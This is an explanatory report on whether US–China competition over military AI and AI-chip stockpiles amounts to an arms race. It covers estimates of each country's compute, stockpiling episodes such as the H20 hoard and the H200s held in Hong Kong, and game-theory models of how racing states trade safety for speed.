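# Military racing and the stockpiling of AI chips by states, and what they do to safety coordination

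## What does it mean for states to race and stockpile AI chips?

States began competing over military uses of artificial intelligence in the mid-2010s and have invested far more in it since 2023. The United States and China are the main rivals. Their armed forces are adding AI to drones, intelligence analysis, logistics and command, while their companies build general-purpose models that can write, program and reason. Both governments treat the supply of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run these models, as a matter of national security. Smaller powers are seeking investment in AI too. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group, President Emmanuel Macron announced around €110 billion of investment pledges for French AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

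People often call military racing and chip stockpiling by states an "AI arms race". The phrase covers several different contests, and researchers disagree about whether it fits any of them. The disagreement matters for safety because a government that believes it is in an arms race may cut testing short and see little point in agreeing to limits with the other side.

### What the chips do, and why governments try to control them

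A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as a question or a picture from a drone's camera, into an output. Each output takes billions of multiplications and additions. An AI chip is a processor built to do thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's H100 is one example, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese one. Nvidia's chips grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images in video games, and officials often call all AI chips GPUs.

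Developers use AI chips to train models and to run them. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but a popular model may answer billions of requests. Most AI chips can do either job, so outsiders can't tell how a country uses its chips from the number it owns. The two uses also overlap more than they once did, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which requires running the models many times.

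"Compute" means either the calculating capacity of a set of chips or the amount of calculation done. The usual unit for a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. An H100 has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them, working for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Five thousand would need 200 days for the same run. A shortage of chips therefore tends to delay a developer rather than stop it, and delay matters a lot to a state that wants a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) before its rival has one. Analysts compare holdings of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed.

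A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments struggle to control these because data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds and engineers can emigrate. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop. They are also expensive, and a single Nvidia H100 has sold for tens of thousands of dollars. Their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia is the leading designer, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge, describes similar concentration across the wider supply chain, where many components are so specialised that only a few firms make them.

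That concentration gives export controls their force. These laws require a government licence to sell certain chips or chipmaking equipment abroad. The AI Now Institute describes American policy under President Biden as an attempt to help the domestic industry expand while denying China the most advanced chips. The policy had opponents at home because it closed a large market to firms such as Nvidia and Oracle. According to the Bennett School essay, the Trump administration has repeatedly reversed itself on chip trade.

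### Working chips and chips in reserve

A chip stockpile, in the strict sense, is a reserve of chips or key components that a buyer acquires before needing them. Most AI chips are instead part of installed compute, meaning they are powered and working in data centres. Commentators often use "stockpile" more loosely, for all the chips a country owns.

The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requests $18.0 billion for the National Defense Stockpile, a reserve of critical materials such as minerals that guards against shortages. It separately requests $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which means mainly government-owned computing centres whose chips would be used once installed rather than stored. Unlike minerals, chips become less useful in storage as faster generations arrive, so a buyer needs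 a particular reason to stockpile them. The most likely reason is fear that the supply will stop. For example, a company that expects tighter export controls next year has good cause to order early.

The distinction between chips in use and chips in storage also matters for any agreement between rivals. A working data centre draws a great deal of power and gives off heat, while crated chips do neither, so a reserve is easier to hide. A state that decided to break the agreement could also use its reserve to expand its computing capacity quickly.

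### Three contests that feed one another

Armed forces compete to field AI for tasks ranging from drone guidance to supply planning. Companies, with varying degrees of state support, compete to build the most capable general models. Governments and companies also compete to secure chips by buying them, learning to make them or keeping them from others. Being ahead means something different in each of these races. A country may have the best models but an army that barely uses them, or plenty of working military drones but a severe shortage of advanced chips.

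In the contest over models, analysts use "lead" to mean how far one competitor is ahead of the next in capability. It is unclear how much a lead is worth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?* in October 2026, saw no finish line. He compared frontier models to cars that go from 300 to 500 miles an hour. The extra speed matters to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else, and in his view extra AI capability likewise matters mainly for cybersecurity and some advanced research. Militaries care about cybersecurity, so a lead could still matter to them.

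Advances in general-purpose AI models are quickly put to military use. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work that November, and Google lifted its ban on weapons and surveillance uses in February 2025. By May 2026, the Pentagon was hurrying to put commercial models into battle management and threat analysis, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Commercial competition can therefore give a government new military capabilities even when nobody designed the models as weapons.

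Military demand adds to the competition for chips. The $46.0 billion request covers a "strategic training core", computing centres alongside the combatant commands that direct US forces, and containerised computers for use in the field. In the same document, the Department of War complains that it has been buying GPU clusters piecemeal. DefenseScoop reported a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" plan for secure data centres and their first fleet of GPUs. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could double-count some of the money. Neither sum is available yet. The $46.0 billion is part of a $350 billion package that needs a separate act of Congress, and *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, November 2026) described the full defence request as a long shot.

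A country's chip supply affects which models it builds and how fast it builds them. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on China's AI industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to race along other lines of progress. Limited access to advanced chips is probably one of those constraints. The Bennett School essay likewise describes China as emphasising practical applications and open models, which anyone can download.

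### Arms races, security dilemmas and safety coordination

In everyday use, an arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their forces in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914 and the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Some scholars define the term more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who limited the term to abnormal growth in military spending by two or more states at once. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign policies, and the growth must come from their rivalry rather than from domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25. Other scholars set different thresholds,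 and a few set none.

A security dilemma is a broader condition, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another state less safe and prompt it to respond. It can arise without a surge in spending or aggressive intent on either side. Scharre illustrates it with a question from Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who asked in 2016 what the United States should do if an adversary gave its machines full control and they made decisions faster than American officers assisted by computers, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate more than it wanted to in order to keep up, until neither had proper control of a battle. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always bad for a state, because it may deter an attack. It does harm when the rival responds and both end up no safer, or worse off, than before.

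Safety coordination means joint or reciprocal steps that rivals take to lower the risk of AI accidents, misuse or loss of control. These steps range from warning each other of incidents to limiting what either side develops. Among the more modest steps, Scharre suggests that states be open about how they test military AI, agree on codes of conduct, and support "Track II" dialogues, in which academics talk where officials cannot yet do so. Limits are more demanding because each side will want verification, a way to check whether the other has kept its promises. Each will also worry about breakout, in which a party leaves an agreement, openly or secretly, and reaches a forbidden capability before others can respond.

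### Is "arms race" the right name?

People on both sides of the argument about military AI have used the phrase "arms race". In 2015 a group of AI researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Five years later Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, argued for moving faster by warning of a "digital arms race with China".

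The term "arms race" fits if rivals are building up against each other, and official documents provide some evidence that they are. The Department of War justifies a set of fast-track AI projects by the need to "stay ahead of our adversaries". Other evidence is weaker. The presidential candidate Andrew Yang said that the United States might be losing the AI arms race and cited China's access to data and its research spending, but both would matter just as much in a purely commercial rivalry. Pascal and Hwang (2019) disagreed with Yang in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* and argued for a mix of competition and cooperation. The Senate's Democratic leader also treated a language model as a sign of military rivalry, speaking of a "Sputnik moment" when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released one in January 2025 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

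Scharre argues against the term "arms race" mainly on the basis of spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" between military organisations. These figures show that AI was not driving defence budgets upward. But they are shares of the budget, and Wallace's test concerns growth. Spending on AI could double every year for several years and still be small compared with spending on ships, aircraft and salaries.

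The American requests for 2027 make the question harder to dismiss. The AI infrastructure item alone would be about 3 per cent of the $1.45 trillion total. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the whole request 42 per cent above the current year's budget, and reported that one office for autonomous warfare would go from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. That growth would easily pass Wallace's numerical threshold, even after inflation. But the request also includes $29.9 billion for run-down barracks and other facilities, which has little to do with China. Congress may also refuse most of the increase. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a Senate committee bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, with $3 billion extra for the same autonomous-warfare office. A budget of about that size would reduce overall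 growth to single digits. Even the full request would not be enough to meet Wallace's definition, which also requires a matching surge in China caused by the rivalry.

The other main objection concerns the nature of AI, which Scharre compares to electricity or the combustion engine. He expects its largest effects on national power to come through the civilian economy. The Bennett School essay goes further and suggests that people have projected a near zero-sum fight between companies onto countries, which can all gain from the technology at once. It also suggests that the arms race metaphor harms "middle powers" by making AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. Broad economic gains that do not come at a rival's expense would support this view. The objection is a good reason not to call all AI development an arms race, but it is weaker evidence that no arms race exists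 within it, because Britain and Germany built their battleships with steel and engines that also served civilian industry.

Critics of the name also think that using it makes matters worse. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger is the perception of a race, which could push every country to deploy unsafe systems, and Scharre advises governments to avoid the phrase for that reason. The AI Now Institute adds that industry has a commercial motive for invoking a race with China, and has done so to oppose a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. These examples concern lobbying and do not show that any military skipped a test.

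Scharre's example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, comes closer. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste can lead to deaths, but not that fear of a rival caused the haste. An AI programme whose managers cut testing because they believed another country was about to get there first would be stronger evidence for the critics.

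## How many AI chips do states have, and who controls them?

The best public estimates of how many AI chips exist come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock had tripled during the year. Some of those chips were not yet running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100e were working at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

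H100e is a rough unit because the institute compares chips only by their rated speed with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. By this measure, one of Google's recent chips, the TPUv7, counts as about 2.3 H100e. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, which matter a great deal for some chips. Nvidia designed its H20 to comply with American export rules, and it has only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the more advanced H200. But *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that data moves in and out of the H20's memory so quickly that the chip is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. A count in H100e therefore understates what China can do with its H20s.

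Epoch AI's estimates also have wide margins of error, with most 90 per cent intervals for particular chips running from about a third below the central figure to half above it. The database covers only five large chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it misses smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

### Owners, users and locations

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, equivalent to about 1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese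 companies rent abroad. It also doesn't measure what the Chinese government owns, because the "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers sales to companies based in the country.

Often one company owns the chips and another uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025 (90 per cent interval 1.25 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic about 1.2 million (0.84 to 1.7 million). Both rented nearly all of this compute from cloud companies. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, they probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. Much of the rest went to selecting advertisements and posts for social media feeds, or to smaller developers. A government in a hurry could in principle switch some of that capacity to training.

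*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares don't show who owns the chips, because the big American companies also run data centres abroad and other firms own chips in America. A single cluster can count towards three countries, depending on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reportedly rents a large cluster in Southeast Asia from Oracle, an American company.

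The three ways of counting chips suit different questions. Location shows which chips a government could inspect or seize on its own soil. A rival's capacity to train models depends on the chips it uses, and use is the hardest of the three to observe from outside.

### Why estimates for China disagree

Estimates of China's compute range from under 1 million H100e to more than 4 million, mostly because they cover different chips and dates. The ChinaTalk analysis added up the chips that China has bought, made, smuggled in and rented. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models seem to need. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made its own count for 2026, which the Russian technology site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Beijing also publishes a total, reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally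 in intelligent computing power* (2026).

| What the estimate covers | Date | China's compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | About 1 million H100e | Epoch AI |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | October 2026 | About 10% of the world total | Epoch AI |
| All chips that Chinese users can reach, including smuggled and rented ones | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | ChinaTalk |
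| The same, by a different count | 2026 | 4.6 million H100e | ServerNews |
| Official "intelligent computing power" | End of 2025 | 1.59 million petaFLOPS, or very roughly 0.8 to 1.6 million H100e | Global Times |

Most of the gap between 1 million and 2.8 million could come from chips that the lower figure leaves out. The lower figure counts chips that Chinese companies own openly. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, brings the total to about 1.7 million. Chips rented abroad and those from the smaller Chinese designers could account for most of the remainder.

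ChinaTalk's second article also arrived at about 2.8 million, but this is weak support for the figure because the estimate assumes that only about 20 per cent of the fleet is working at any moment. At 40 per cent, the same workload would need half as many chips.

The official total is hard to convert into a number of chips because its number format isn't given. An H100 manages about one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so the table gives a range. Speakers at a computing conference in Hunan put the total at 2,592 exaflops, or 2.59 million petaFLOPS, for the end of September 2026, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. That would be a rise of 63 per cent in nine months. China has 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to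 the same report.

Satellite images provide a check on individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e by August 2026, nearly double its May figure, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The researchers estimated how much heat the site's cooling equipment could remove, inferred the electrical power from that, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate the chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The site has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than all Chinese companies openly owned eight months earlier.

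China is short of AI chips, not electricity or buildings. It has about 24 gigawatts of working data-centre capacity against 56 in the United States, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting. China has another 50 gigawatts under construction or planned. The United States has a little over twice as much data-centre power capacity as China, but about seven times as much AI compute located on its territory. The power figures probably include data centres that do little AI work, and Nvidia's latest chips get about 2.5 times as much computing from the same electricity as Huawei's, so comparing the two countries by gigawatts overstates China's AI computing power.

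### What governments own and what they could take

Governments own a small share of AI chips. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that private companies held 80 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity, according to *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, an article in the newsletter Superintelligence. The other 20 per cent would include universities as well as governments, and that share has probably shrunk since because large companies have bought so many chips.

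Some publicly funded supercomputers are well documented. El Capitan, which the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Each machine has less than 1 per cent of Google's compute.

India's government mainly subsidises access instead, paying part of the bill when start-ups and researchers rent chips from private providers. Those providers had offered more than 38,000 chips by late 2025. Companies and states are harder to tell apart in the Gulf. Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs largely to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, so a table of corporate owners would omit much of the state control.

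Military holdings are even harder to determine because Epoch AI's ownership data has no separate category for armed forces. Any chips they own would fall under "other" or, for China, within the national total. The American military also rents cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and those chips count as company property.

The Department of War's request for $46.0 billion of AI infrastructure would change this if Congress approved it. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana has roughly 700,000 H100e and cost about $35 billion. At the same price, the request would buy around 920,000 H100e, nearly as much as all Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because secure military sites would cost more and newer chips would provide more computing power per dollar.

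The Chinese state has some control over compute that it doesn't own. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can assign work to 110,000 petaFLOPS of their capacity, about 7 per cent of the official total, for industry, research and government services. Arrangements can be mixed, as at Horinger, where Huawei owns the chips but the campus is part of a state programme to build data centres in the country's west.

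In an emergency, a state's legal powers over AI chips would matter more than who owns them. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, and its wording covers services as well as goods. China's 2010 mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property after declaring a mobilisation. A government that took over a data centre would still need the company's engineers and software to run it, so requisition would work better if the owner cooperated.

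### Who has been stockpiling?

The clearest case of hoarding came before April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had expected the ban since the previous year and built up about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Klotz's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. They had asked Nvidia to deliver their whole order by the end of May, but the ban came a month too early for that. The companies were protecting their own supply against a foreign government's decision. Many of the chips may never have spent long in storage, because there was already work for them. Tencent, for example, was adding DeepSeek's model to its messaging app WeChat. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100e, less than 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

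Chinese companies have also stockpiled parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Huawei and other Chinese firms reportedly bought this memory in bulk from Samsung in 2024, ahead of an American ban. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable memory in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's, and expects the shortage to limit Huawei's output until about 2028.

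Huawei also obtained unfinished processors, reportedly more than 2 million, that TSMC had made for an intermediary. An Ascend 910C combines two of these processors and has about 76 per cent of an H100's speed. Two million would make a million 910Cs, the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, if Huawei had enough memory for them and none failed in assembly. Huawei may have used most of the processors by now. The buyer was again a company, but Beijing relies so heavily on Huawei that the company's commercial interests are difficult to separate from the state's.

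The largest stock of finished chips in recent reporting was in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s were in storage in early November 2026, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld permission for large imports. Several internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, for training only, because officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips. The H200s were in demand on the mainland, where a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

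The companies wanted the chips in their data centres but the government kept them out, so the stockpile built up without either planning it. Beijing could release the chips by issuing permits, which gives it something like a reserve.

Beijing held the chips back because it fears depending on American technology. It has ordered companies to find alternatives to Nvidia's most advanced products and plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) over five years on data centres that use at least 80 per cent local technology, according to *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Business Times. Data centres that choose Chinese chips can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water. Morgan Stanley analysts expect China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent by the end of the decade.

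This policy leaves China with less compute than it could have now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. To get round the shortage, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

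Beijing's decision to keep out H200s looks like preparation for a long rivalry, since a government that believed the next year or two would decide the AI race would probably have let them in. But Beijing may also have wanted leverage in trade talks with Washington.

### How fast a stockpile shrinks in importance

An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 600,000 H100e. That is 3 per cent of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. But world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the Hong Kong chips' share would halve about every nine months. It would fall to 1.2 per cent of a stock of 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, and to 0.4 per cent of 135 million a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom,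 which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e, more than three times the amount in Hong Kong.

The chips would matter more to China than to the world as a whole. They equal about 13 per cent of the 4.6 million H100e that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates China can use in 2026. That share will shrink if the total reaches 8.8 million in 2027, as the institute expects, with rented foreign chips rising from 1 million to 2.8 million.

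AI chips age more slowly than these percentages suggest. They generally last for several years, although specialists dispute the exact figure, and a chip stored in a warehouse can still do as many calculations as when it was new, though it uses more electricity than a newer chip would. An old stockpile is therefore a poor way to keep up with a rival that buys new chips every quarter, but it remains useful to a state that wants to train one particular AI model, because the computation that model requires doesn't rise when other countries buy more chips.

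### From chips to a training run

Suppose that a state had 200,000 H100e to spare for three months. Each performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs get perhaps 40 per cent of the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

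Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest training run with a published estimate. In theory, 200,000 H100e could match that in 90 days. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and developers have since disclosed little that outsiders could use to make newer estimates. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run by December 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 1.6 million H100e over 90 days.

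If every chip ran at 40 per cent of its rated speed, Horinger would need about six months to do as much computation as training Grok 4 required, while Colossus 2 would need less than two weeks.

These estimates assume ideal conditions. The chips have to be in one place or connected by very fast links between sites, so a million H20s divided among three competing companies don't amount to one large cluster. The estimates could also be too low, because a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same chips.

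The calculation also covers only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other research. A state with 200,000 spare H100e might be able to repeat a method that already worked, but it would have little compute left to find a better one.

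## Why might a race lead a state to take less care?

A government that fears losing a race has a reason to skimp on safety, even if it knows that an accident would harm everyone. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how strong that reason is. Their models show what states would have to want, know and fear for a race to make them careless. The models can't prove that any government has behaved this way, but people can compare those conditions with the real world.

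### When precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, meaning everything that helps it build AI quickly. Each also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

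A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows the other's capability. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower can do one of two things. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. Or it can overtake by taking fewer precautions. Since the follower starts behind, it has to set its own safety just below s − lead. It would then win a prize worth 1 with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth almost s − lead. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as

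s − lead ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

The leader's payoff from winning equals its safety level, s, so it wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It therefore raises s to lead / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower could overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, but it would get slightly less than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would overtake, because it could get almost 0.4 by doing so and only 0.3 by giving way. When enmity is only 0.2, the leader can choose full safety with the same lead, because the follower would get 0.8 by giving way and slightly less by overtaking.

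Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and justify it by the same point, where the second team stops gaining from extra risk. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) repeat the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The follower never wins, but it still makes the leader less careful. In the first example, the follower keeps its own safety at 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, so the follower would win if the leader took any more care.

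Both teams would do better with full safety, which would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and overtaking the leader. An agreement on full safety therefore needs a way to stop the follower from breaking it.

Extra competitors raise the risk of disaster because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink. If enmity is 1 and capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

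Lower enmity makes the leader safer at any given lead. Bova and colleagues looked at lowering it by having firms promise to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, so that losing the race would be less bad for them. If the winner gave away half of the prize, and its rivals valued the donated share as much as if they had won it themselves, enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. States could make similar promises to share the benefits of AI, but a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, a problem Bova and colleagues discuss for firms.

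### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less about one another. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster for two teams, each with a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
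| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Such a team has an even chance of being ahead, so it has less to gain from taking risks. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut safety because that is their best hope of winning. A dangerous victory then requires both teams to be weak, since a strong team would beat a weak one and could take more care. If both capabilities are public, a dangerous victory only requires the teams to be close in capability. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are more often close than both weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. The right-hand column shows that private knowledge can be more dangerous when teams differ little in capability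 and dislike each other less.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a different conclusion by adding luck to the model. In their version, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score usually wins. A number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a small advantage matters. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning when m is 6, and more than 99 per cent when m is 50.

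States in a close race have less reason to cut safety when luck affects the outcome, because a small cut no longer guarantees victory. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the payoffs imply a safety level of 2 / (m × e), capped at 1, where e is enmity. With enmity of 0.9, they choose about 0.04 at m = 50, 0.37 at m = 6 and full safety at m = 2. Without luck, they would take no precautions, because neither has a lead.

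In both models, public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, and harder if they discover they are close. Luck makes the second effect smaller, so Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness (m) is high. As m grows without limit, their model reproduces the other model's formula, min(1, lead / e), so the two differ mainly in how predictable the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. On that reasoning, publicising capabilities would be more dangerous in a race to train larger versions of a familiar AI model than in a race to find a new method.

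Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that states knowing only their own capability are no safer than states knowing neither side's, so their support for openness concerns information about the rival. They also find that risk grows if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each state's own care then protects it less. This condition seems likely to hold for AI, since losing a race wouldn't stop a state from running its own models.

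Four historical cases, including the space race and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, illustrate the effects of information. They mostly show how fast states built or tested technology and give little evidence about which precautions those states dropped, so they support the model's account of competition better than its account of safety.

A large lead doesn't always reduce risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, models a race that unfolds over time. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, whereas in Armstrong's model a wider gap can only lower risk.

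Information also lets rivals react to each other, which none of the one-shot models can capture because their teams choose only once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two rival firms would do this without a government forcing them, and suggested that the answer might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm in their model can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's AI is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

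Suppose two firms are level, their profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if both raced, and safety advances at half their top speed. If both paced themselves by keeping to the safety threshold, their profits would grow by 2 per cent a year. Both would then be better off pacing if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than 2 per cent a year. Each might still be tempted to run ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh also worked out when pacing is stable. They found that firms race when the risk is low and pace when it is high, and that either outcome is stable in between. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier.

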